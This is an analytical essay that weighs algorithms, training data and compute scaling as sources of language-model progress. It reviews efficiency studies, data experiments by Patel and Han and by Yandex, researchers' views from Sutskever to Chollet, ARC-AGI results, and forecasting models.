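Amodei's guess of fourfold a year is harder to fit into this scheme. Byrnes takes it to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, far more than the core learning algorithm seems to have provided. He attributes much of the rest to double-counted optimisations and perhaps to data. One commenter replied that Amodei was describing the present rate and had said it was lower in the past. The rate could well have risen, since more researchers now work on the problem and AI systems may help them. Byrnes doubts that it rose much, because the easy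 improvements should have come first.

One comment, drafted largely by an AI model, listed many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and credited a newer optimiser called Muon with a roughly twofold gain on its own. A reply, apparently from one of the paper's researchers, said that these techniques came after the period the paper covers, which ends in 2023. They are still a good reason not to project the slow rate of those years onto 2024 to 2026. Small improvements can also add up. In a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as quickly as possible, entrants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate changes, though that figure is for time and includes better use of the chips.

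The same commenter noted that DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models reached a given score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with about a tenth of the compute that two open model families needed in 2023. No obvious difference in algorithms explained the gap. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so the example might show the value of data.

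### Why RLHF and reasoning fall outside

Most of these studies measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. Neither RLHF nor reinforcement learning for reasoning is meant to improve this prediction, so a model can become much more useful without improving on this measure.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that post-training still belongs under efficiency, because a small model with RLHF and reasoning training can match a larger one without them. This is true on benchmarks, and Ho and Berg used this kind of comparison to arrive at a tenfold gain for reasoning models. But benchmark scores also rise when developers train on better data or on material close to the test, so measuring progress by benchmarks instead of loss includes gains that the loss-based studies mostly exclude.

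A yearly rate is also hard to calculate because few developers publish how much compute they spent on post-training. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, found only one estimate of the rate, a threefold yearly gain that Anthropic describes as informal and does not explain.

The approach also has a limit that better data would not remove. Hernandez and Brown measured how much the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell over time. This measure captures a method that halves the compute needed to match an old model, but not one that lets a model do something for the first time, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they had observed.

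## Data as a rival explanation, 2023 to 2026

Studies of pre-training efficiency tend to credit "algorithms" with whatever gains compute cannot explain. Several researchers think better training data produced most of these gains. James Betker made an early version of this claim in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He had noticed that convolutional networks and transformers generate the same images if they train on the same dataset for long enough. He concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that everything else is a means of delivering compute efficiently.

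If Betker is right, the data decides what a model eventually learns, but the method still matters a great deal because it decides how much compute the learning takes. Laboratories have limited budgets, so they may never reach the same result with a method that needs 100 times the compute.

### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge applied a similar idea to forecasting in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters usually divide progress into compute and algorithms, and he wanted to add data as a third category. He argued that better data accounted for much of the progress credited to algorithms over the previous three years or so. His main exception was reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which he said also depends heavily on its datasets.

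Millidge's best example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 of 2025. They have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to the data. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and Qwen3 on large amounts of model-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tasks models are tested on. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have coached it for an exam since birth. He expects that Llama 2 knows more about untested subjects, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

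He also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. The laboratories still spend much more on compute.

Millidge says he is arguing from experience and offers no detailed evidence. Qwen3's text collection was also bigger, so part of its lead comes from scale. The exam comparison is also open to doubt, because a model trained specifically for the tests may have improved less at everything else. To settle the matter, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new text with the same compute, and said he would bet that the datasets mattered more.

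In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho finds the argument plausible but incomplete. His best guess is that software improves about tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the differences in architecture seem far too small to explain that. But some studies exclude models trained on other models' output and still find very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that better data explains the rest.

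### Training on text that models wrote

*Distillation* trains one model on the output of another, usually a larger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, adds that developers can train a model to quickly give answers that previously took longer thinking. He thinks distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year.

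Developers also use models to write training text from scratch. Microsoft trained its small Phi models mostly on such text, and they outperformed most models outside the leading group, according to Air Street Press' *Data acquisition strategies for AI*. Microsoft published little about how it made the text, so the company Hugging Face tried to reproduce it by having an open model write 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories.

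Rewriting existing text can help too. Yandex, the Russian search company, tested this for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). A model that trained repeatedly on the same encyclopedia pages answered 59.5% of factual questions correctly. Another model, trained on the pages together with rewritten versions and questions about them, scored 6.9 points higher. One rewrite turned a sentence about the founding of Saint Petersburg into a guide's remarks to tourists on a riverboat. The rewrites contained no new facts, so the gain came from presenting the same facts in several ways.

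The benefit did not carry over directly to larger runs. When Yandex added the rewritten text to a much bigger collection, scores on factual questions sometimes fell below those from shorter runs. Yandex thinks each useful fact now appeared too rarely in training, and it recovered the gain by rewriting far more pages.

### Morris's four sources of data

Jack Morris, another AI researcher, made a broader claim in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* (2025). He argues that the methods behind the big advances date from the 1990s or earlier, and that each advance mattered because it let models learn from a new source of data at scale. By his account, deep neural networks made it possible to learn from ImageNet (a database of labelled pictures), transformers from the internet, RLHF from human judgements, and reasoning models from "verifiers" such as calculators and compilers.

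The transformer fits the data explanation only loosely. LSTMs had already learned from ordinary text, and the transformer mainly made it practical to process more of it. Morris suggests that LSTMs or state-space models might have worked instead. He cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it matched a BERT-like transformer on the same data. That shows that two designs can reach the same result, but it is little evidence of how much compute each would need at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on identical text, the transformer's compute advantage over an LSTM grew with the size of the training run.

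RLHF fits the data explanation better than instruction tuning does. Developers had to collect new data for RLHF, namely people's judgements of a model's answers, and DPO later did about as well with the same kind of judgements and a simpler algorithm. For instruction tuning, FLAN reused existing datasets and added only the instructions.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which is missing from Morris's list, contradicts his claim because it used no new data and no training. Even if GPT-3 had learned from worked solutions on the web, it had done so by 2020, and the advance was finding out how to use that data.

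For reasoning models, the claim is half right. The model's own attempts, graded by a program, are a new kind of training data. But compilers are decades old, and sets of math problems with known answers existed well before o1. Compilers and problem sets became a useful source of rewards only once scaling had produced base models that could solve some of the problems.

Morris himself describes each method as unlocking its source of data. If the data was unusable without the method, the method deserves some credit, even if someone else would soon have found a substitute.

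### Patel and Han's experiment

In September 2026 the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one openly published training recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a classifier to select text likely to improve a model.

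They combined each of the seven recipes with each of the seven collections at a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To see how results changed with compute, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs for each point. At every budget they varied model size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. All models used the same tokeniser and read at most 2,048 tokens at a time.

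They calculated compute-equivalent gains from scores on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They could not compare the models by loss on one fixed text, because the models had trained on different kinds of text.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Text only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 | About 15 (calculated from the yearly figure) |

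The gain from better text was therefore more than three times the gain from better recipes. Patel and Han consider the two mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a text effect explains 88% of the variation in scores at a single budget. In terms of compute, however, the gains overlap, since the total gain is a factor of 15 and would be 44 if they multiplied. Both findings could hold if scores rise more slowly at larger budgets. Even so, the 2025 recipe seems to add little for a developer who already has the 2025 text, at least at this scale.

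Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on recipes mattered less. In their view, it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow and texts get longer, training becomes unstable or runs out of memory. Mixture-of-experts, changes in where normalisation is applied, and FlashAttention reduced these problems. Small runs don't have these problems, so they can't show how much solving them helps.

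Their largest run used a tenth of the compute of the first GPT and about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's, and they give reasons why the result may not hold for the largest models. Small models have little capacity, so each poor page does more harm, whereas a large model may be able to learn from almost everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat many times. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) also cites research finding that the value of filtered data depends on the compute budget. Repetition is a bigger problem for leading models, because developers train them on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends to keep them small and cheap to run.

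Scale could also increase the advantage of newer text collections. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough to use without repetition. A run the size of GPT-3's would have gone through it 33 times. The experiment therefore mostly measured the quality of the text and hardly tested the value of more text. It also left out model-written text and expert data, since most of the collections were selected from the same web crawl.

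The short texts also hid some differences between recipes. Researchers at the Allen Institute (Ai2) found that models with nearly identical scores on standard tests could, after further training to handle long texts, differ by more than 26 points on a test with texts of 32,000 tokens. The differences came from the architecture.

### Evidence from larger runs

Yandex ran a similar comparison with about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP per model, 3,600 times Patel and Han's largest budget. It trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, and kept every earlier change as it added the next:

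| Model | Average | Facts | Mathematics | Programming | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.0 | 55.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 | 53.4 |
| New text added | 67.0 | 60.1 | 72.8 | 79.2 | 55.8 |
| New architecture added | 68.6 | 61.4 | 72.1 | 82.0 | 59.1 |
| New training settings added | 69.1 | 62.3 | 75.4 | 80.7 | 58.1 |

New text produced nearly two thirds of the total improvement. The architecture did more on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, where chains of thought help. Yandex's baseline already had a modern architecture, so this doesn't measure the gains from six years of recipes. Yandex also wrote some of the tests, partly in response to weaknesses it had seen in its models, and the same weaknesses guided its choice of text.

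*Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares three public text collections using NVIDIA's runs, each with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Models trained on the three collections averaged 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2 across ten tasks. This spread is larger than the gain from the new kind of layer the paper proposes, so its experiments all use the same text. These results and Yandex's make it unlikely that the effect of data disappears above 10¹⁹ FLOP, though both come from runs well below the scale of leading models.

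### Why studies of loss find no such effect

Gundlach and colleagues used the same text for every model. Ho and colleagues scored models by how well they predicted ordinary text, and training on solved mathematics problems does little to improve that score. Better data can therefore explain little or none of the improvement that either study measured.

In the discussion of Millidge's post, a commenter pointed out that the figures in the paper by Gundlach and colleagues are based on loss and so provide little information about data's contribution, though they might seem to limit it to at most a factor of 3 over 11 years. A co-author agreed that the paper did not address the data behind improvements in ability more broadly.

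Lower loss does not always mean higher test scores, even when the data is fixed. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports a set of pre-training runs whose losses were all within 1% of the best, but the run with the lowest loss did not have the highest test scores. At Yandex, rankings of models by loss on held-out training documents agreed with rankings by test scores only 42% of the time. Agreement rose to 87–94% when Yandex measured loss on text it had selected for relevance to the tests.

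Test scores have the opposite bias, because training on text that resembles the tests raises them. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection rich in legal opinions, patents and biomedical papers, did worse on tests written in ordinary web English than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The 12-fold gain therefore probably overstates the improvement in general ability, and the studies of loss don't show by how much.

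### Scale, engineering or idea

Patel and Han found the 12-fold gain at equal compute, and most of it came from choosing better text. Supporters of the pure-scaling view, which credits progress to more compute and more data, could claim the whole gain only by counting better text as more data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates three meanings of "more data": a greater quantity of the same kind, better quality, and coverage of missing knowledge or skills. Only the first is scale in the ordinary sense.

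Most improvements in quality look like engineering. Yandex, for example, wanted to select factual pages with an accurate 8-billion-parameter classifier, but running it on the whole collection would have taken over 200,000 GPU hours. Classifiers that needed less compute discarded most pages first, which cut the total compute more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant pages. Any well-funded laboratory could have done the same. If the 12-fold gain also counts as engineering, the new-ideas view is weaker, because compute that grows 4.1-fold a year would make up the difference in less than two years.

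Gaps in what the data covers are harder to make up for with compute. Yandex looked up pages that would have helped its model answer test questions and found that 41% had never been in its raw collection and that its filters had discarded another 24%. A model cannot learn a fact by training longer on text that doesn't contain it. Adding web pages is hardly a new idea, but some data exists only because somebody invented a way to produce it, such as raters' comparisons for RLHF and a model's own checked solutions for reasoning. These are the cases where better data supports the new-ideas view, and studies of pre-training text leave them out.

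## Scaling or new ideas: how researchers read the record, 2023 to 2026

People can accept all of these measurements and still disagree about what drove progress. Since 2023, several researchers who built leading models and some well-known critics have given their interpretations in interviews and essays.

### Sutskever in 2023 and 2025

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet and GPT-3 papers and was OpenAI's chief scientist when Patel interviewed him in 2023. One chapter of the interview is titled "New ideas are overrated", which is Patel's phrase. Sutskever said that coming up with new ideas was a modest part of his work and that the main activity was understanding, by which he meant working out why a network had behaved unexpectedly and which experiment to run next. He called AlexNet a new understanding of very old things.

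Patel also asked whether superhuman AI would need more breakthroughs as important as the transformer, or whether the necessary insights had already been published. Sutskever saw little difference between the two, because researchers often make progress by noticing that something familiar had a useful property all along. Neural networks and backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to correct each parameter, were both old, but he called the realization of how much a big network trained that way could do a giant conceptual breakthrough. He expected a few more advances of this kind, and thought everyone would find them obvious afterwards.

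He made an exception for the transformer, which he thought almost nobody had found obvious. That is compatible with the evidence that someone else would soon have found it, since a few groups working on the same problem would have been enough.

By November 2025 Sutskever had left OpenAI and was running Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, when people tried many things to see what worked, and that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling. He thought the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers.

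In his account, scaling took over because it was a safe investment. A company that put more compute and data into pre-training knew it would get a better model, whereas money spent on research might produce nothing. Companies therefore all pursued scaling, until there were more companies than ideas. He said this period was ending because training text is finite and because computers are already so large that he doubted another hundredfold increase would transform what models can do.

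Sutskever also argued that testing an idea takes little compute. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs of 2017, which he equated to about two of today's. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue support this view. Patel objected that people came to trust the transformer only as they tested it at larger and larger scale. Sutskever agreed, but thought his own company had enough compute to prove its ideas. He has an interest in this being true, because his company had raised $3 billion, while public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5–6 billion a year.

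His periods are rough, as he admitted, and they fit the four advances badly because InstructGPT, chain-of-thought prompting and o1 all appeared during his age of scaling. The periods better describe where companies put their money.

Sutskever's views changed less than the titles of the interviews suggest. In 2023 he already said that the data would run out one day and developers would then need other ways to improve their models. He thought the existing approach would go very far but probably wouldn't be quite the form taken by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. In 2025 he expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out".

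### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

In his 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei separated the efficiency gains that companies find regularly from rarer changes in what they scale. They mainly scaled pre-training from 2020 to 2023, then added reinforcement learning for chains of thought in 2024. Spending on this reinforcement learning was still so small that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could produce good reasoning models at about the same time. He expected this to stop as spending rose.

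This led him to an unusual judgement of DeepSeek's two releases. He thought V3, the pre-trained model, was the real innovation, and R1 was much less interesting because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He considered even V3 to be in line with the trend. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold in a year, and V3 was about a factor of 2 behind American models developed a year earlier, then a training cost eight times lower than theirs was normal.

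A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the organisation ARC Prize considered significantly more important than R1. Perhaps the large laboratories already knew that a model could learn to reason without human examples in post-training, but they had not published evidence of it.

Amodei described a more general theory to Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* in February 2026. In a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he had argued that clever techniques matter very little and that only a few things matter a lot. He recalled seven. Four are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that developers can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal through reinforcement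 learning. The last two concern numerical stability, which keeps a large run from breaking down.

Amodei dated the document to 2017, but also said that GPT had just come out, which happened in June 2018. Both dates are before Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which Amodei regards as basically the same hypothesis. He gave the list from memory, though the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* doubts that he adjusted it to fit later events.

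Amodei said he had seen little since then that contradicts the hypothesis, and that reinforcement learning now scales as pre-training did. He may have seen little because the hypothesis rules out little. RLHF and reasoning training both gave models a new objective, which is on the list, and better normalisation counts as numerical stability, so inventing any of these would still confirm the hypothesis. Evidence against it would have to be something like a method that learned as much from a thousandth of the data, which is close to what Sutskever hopes to find.

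Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2025 that people often imagine AI progress needs huge intellectual breakthroughs, but that a lot of it is more like engineering, where developers do much more of the same. He attributed the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 mostly to applying more compute to the same techniques.

Todd explained reasoning models in a similar way, as a simple method that worked once base models had become reliable enough. This explanation is incomplete, because strong enough base models existed at least a year before o1. He also called reasoning training a new paradigm, and traced deep learning to insights from the 1970s and 1980s that needed more data and compute to work. His claim that engineering makes up much of the work leaves room for a few ideas that the rest depends on.

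### Chollet and the o3 result

The AI researcher François Chollet created ARC-AGI, a series of tests of how well a system handles tasks it has never seen. In the first version, each puzzle uses coloured grids to show a few examples of a rule, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Among language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

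In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "architecture is everything". He argued that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to this score, and that further progress depended on new ideas. In his view, older language models stored millions of small programs and fetched the one that matched the prompt, but could not combine them into a new program for an unfamiliar task. He thought o3 could do this by searching through possible chains of thought while it worked on a puzzle.

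By AI Impacts' measure, o3's score was a large jump. Models had gained 1.25 points a year, so going from 5% to 75.7% would have taken 57 years at that rate, well over the ten-year threshold. None of the gains in earlier sections came near it.

But the figure depends on comparing o3 only with other language models. Years earlier, programs that tried many possible rules could reach up to 50%. By the time of the o3 test, a large combination of low-compute entries to a public competition scored 81% on a separate private set of puzzles. OpenAI had also trained the tested version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and Chollet's team had no version without that training to compare it with.

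The result is also weaker evidence for new ideas than Chollet's conclusion implies. He wanted to explain the steps from GPT-4o to o1 and from o1 to o3. The first came with a new kind of training, but the best-known change in the second is that OpenAI used perhaps ten times as much reinforcement learning. If so, much of the improvement he credited to architecture came from scaling the new method.

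Giving o3 more compute while it answered helped less. Using 172 times as much per puzzle raised its score from 75.7% to 87.5%, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase.

Chollet labelled his account of how o3 works as speculation, and one part of it soon looked doubtful. He wrote that systems of this kind rely on chains of thought that human experts have written and labelled, but a month later DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which needed none in post-training.

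François Chollet attributes the breakthroughs of the 2010s largely to the falling cost of computing, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, but he complains that the focus on ever larger models led people to mistake memorised skills for general intelligence. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) described the main theme of that year's competition as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its answer to a single task. They maintained that what leading models already knew still limited their reasoning.

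GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 was a test of that view. This third version of ARC-AGI consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score as 62.7%. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The magazine also reports that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for AGI earlier.

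ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people to learn a game, even when they solved it. In one set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the result a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

Part of Astra's score depended on ordinary software. In the standard test, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. When ARC Prize used OpenAI's own method, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, the best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. At a low reasoning effort setting, the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. This engineering change to how the software handles memory raised the score more than many published training advances have raised scores on their own tests, though it helped only because the model had useful reasoning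 to keep.

### Marcus, LeCun and Hassabis

The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to work together with symbols, meaning explicit representations of objects and rules like those in algebra or a computer program. In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he warned that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding.

Within hours of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it was "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI system builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He was referring to Astra's notes on the games, which recorded objects, positions and planned moves in a compact code the model devised itself. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust this ability is, and that he expects the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

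The notes support his claim that symbols are useful, but they are weaker evidence that developers have to build symbols into the system. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, Astra may have learned to write such notes in training. Sutton, who wants systems to discover structure for themselves, could count that as a success for his approach.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more testable prediction in 2022. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves with it, but no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about what happens to the object. LeCun had publicised the example, so the answer could have been in its training text, and one question proves little about physical understanding. But he had argued that text could not teach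 such facts at any scale, and models have since learned many of them.

LeCun's wider position did not depend on the example. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed systems that learn to predict how the world changes, largely by watching it, and use those predictions to plan. He often points out how quickly people learn, and Sutskever mentioned one of his examples to Patel, that a young person can learn to drive in about ten hours. Larger models and reasoning training have not brought AI close to learning from so little data.

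Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is between the two camps. In late 2025 he said developers should push scaling as far as it will go, but he suspected AGI would also need one or two more breakthroughs. In June 2023, as Chollet noted in his article on o3, Hassabis had hinted that DeepMind was working on combining language models with search. At least one large laboratory was therefore looking beyond bigger pre-training runs more than a year before o1.

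### What each side expected before o1

Both sides of the scaling debate cite reasoning models as support. Amodei treats them as something new to scale, while Chollet treats them as proof that scaling the earlier approach was not enough. Each side's writing from before these models appeared is a better guide to the dispute than its later comments.

| Who and when | What they expected | What happened |
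|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2017 or 2018 (as he recalled it in 2026) | Compute, data and an objective that scales would be enough, including objectives for reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning did scale, at a higher cost per gain than pre-training |
| Gwern, 2020 | Larger networks would show more sophisticated behaviour, and later systems might add reinforcement learning | Both happened |
| Marcus, 2022 | Scaling would hit a wall, and systems would need symbols | GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 a year later; reasoning models write symbolic notes |
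| LeCun, 2022 | Text could not teach basic physical facts | GPT-4 got his example right |
| Sutskever, 2023 | Better base models and special training would fix multi-step reasoning | Special training did most of it in 2024 |

None of the supporters of scaling in the table committed themselves to a strict version of the pure-scaling view. In 2022, that version would have implied that the GPT-3 recipe, with ten or a hundred times the compute, would be enough for hard mathematics. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 on AIME shows that this would have been wrong at the sizes anyone has tried. Sutskever came closest to forecasting o1. He told Patel that models were already quite good at multi-step reasoning when allowed to think out loud, and that dedicated training would make them better.

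Progress continued without a method from outside the existing toolkit, so the record does not fit the new-ideas view either. Developers kept the transformer and added a mostly familiar form of reinforcement learning. Marcus and LeCun were right that pre-training alone would leave gaps in reasoning, but the methods they recommended did not narrow those gaps; other methods did.

Chollet's test held up better than his forecast. ARC-AGI had been public since 2019, and GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all did very badly on it, so he had identified a weakness that several rounds of scaling had barely reduced. In mid-2024, months before o3, he still doubted that approaches built only on language models would solve it. Whether o3 counts as such an approach depends on whether his guess that it uses search is right.

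These comparisons favour people who made broad predictions. Amodei and Gwern correctly predicted that some scalable method would work. LeCun wrongly predicted that models would never learn a specific fact, but his prediction was more useful because it could be proved wrong.

### Disputes about facts

The most important factual dispute is whether skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over to tasks that no program can check. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees them carry over substantially. He compared this to the change from GPT, which trained on a narrow set of books and adapted poorly to other text, to GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the web and began to pick up new tasks. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern once developers train on a wide enough range of goals.

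Sutskever thinks today's models resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but has a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100. He suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on. That would explain why models do well on difficult tests but alternate between two mistakes when asked to fix a bug. There is little published evidence on this, and Ho and Berg's results on tasks that are hard to score automatically were mixed.

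This stems from a disagreement about why people learn from so little data. Amodei suggests that evolution has already prepared people for much of what they learn, while a language model starts from random numbers, so pre-training is partly a substitute for evolution. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But he argues that it can't explain why people quickly learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning. If he is right, there is a better method to find, and more compute would not replace it.

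Sutskever thinks better generalisation would provide something that more compute cannot, but he does not think this is true of every missing method. A value function, such as the second network in PPO, lets a model learn partway through a problem instead of waiting for the final result. Sutskever expects it to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but said that developers could get the same results more slowly without one, so its benefit would be equivalent to having more compute.

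The returns to more reinforcement learning are also an empirical question. Amodei reports that scores rise steadily with each multiplicative increase in training, both in mathematics contests and on other tasks. Ord accepts that the rise is steady but finds it shallow. They could both be right about the curve and still disagree about whether more training is worth the money.

### Disputes about the word

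Other disagreements disappear once the speakers define their terms. Chollet calls o3's advance a matter of architecture, Amodei calls reasoning training a new type of scaling, and Sutskever has called it a different type of scaling while doubting that "scaling" is the right word. All three accept that developers added a training stage and then put far more compute into it. Chollet uses "architecture" to cover everything the system does, including how it works on a problem. In most technical writing the word means the design of the network, and nobody has shown that o3's network differs much from GPT-4o's.

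They also have different tests for a breakthrough. Chollet asks whether the old method could have produced the ability with more compute. Amodei looks at whether a result is on the expected cost curve and how easily other companies can match it. Todd mostly looks at what researchers spend their effort on. R1 arguably passed Chollet's test and failed Amodei's. DeepSeek-V3 could not have matched it in mathematics with a few more months of pre-training, but other companies had similar models within months.

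Opinion surveys run into the same problem. In a survey of 475 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. They answered soon after o1 and R1 appeared. Some may have counted reinforcement learning for reasoning as a current approach, and others may have seen it as the new idea that scaling needed.

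## What the classification does to forecasts, 2024 to 2026

Forecasters have to project improvements in methods as well as growth in compute, and how they classify past advances affects their forecasts. They can treat better methods as a steady yearly gain, as a gain that appears only when compute grows, or as the result of rare ideas that arrive at unpredictable times.

### A steady yearly gain

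AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces compute-based forecasting to researchers such as Hans Moravec, who compared computers with the brain. In 1988 he predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, counting expected improvements in algorithms as extra compute. Her median forecast was 2050. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites an argument that this forecast was more than a decade too late because she underestimated how fast methods improve.

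*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, makes the improvement depend on research spending:

Ṡ/S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is the number of effective operations that one actual operation is worth, Ṡ is its rate of change, and I is spending on software research. The constant θ sets how productive research is overall, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. When spending grows at a steady rate, S eventually grows λ/φ times as fast. If λ equals φ, for example, tripling spending every year eventually triples the efficiency of methods every year.

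Training compute does not appear in this equation. In GATE, methods would keep improving after training runs stopped growing, as long as research spending continued to rise and efficiency stayed below the model's physical limits. GATE's developers acknowledge that the model reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores differences between small and large runs.

Gundlach and colleagues place GATE among the forecasts that assume smooth gains at any level of compute, along with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In *AI 2027*, gains speed up because AI agents take over research and make it ten times as fast by mid-2027.

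### A gain that needs compute

If rising compute produced most of the measured progress in methods, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, limits on energy, chips or permits would slow progress in methods as well as compute growth.

Under both assumptions in the table, methods improve threefold a year while compute grows 4.1-fold, so the two assumptions fit the past equally well. In the last column, the gain from methods is a power of the growth in compute.

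| Yearly growth in compute | Growth in effective compute, steady gain | Growth in effective compute, gain tied to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 12.3-fold | 12.3-fold |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 3.4-fold |
| None | 3-fold | None |

A forecaster can't tell the two apart from years in which compute grew steadily, and most of the record consists of such years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, includes an extreme version for illustration. In it, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Making the methods 100 times better does not raise it, because there is too little compute to use them. Doubling the compute as well raises it to 40,000. Under the usual assumption that capability is A × T, the better methods alone would have raised it 100-fold.

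Cunningham and colleagues say the bias towards large runs has been conclusively shown, but the experiments are too small to establish that. In February 2026, Ho also noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits the compute-tied view badly. He thought better data was the more likely explanation.

### Ideas that arrive rarely

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they reconstructed to a single change of architecture. They therefore describe progress as "more punctuated than smooth" and suggest that future gains may depend on new architectures.

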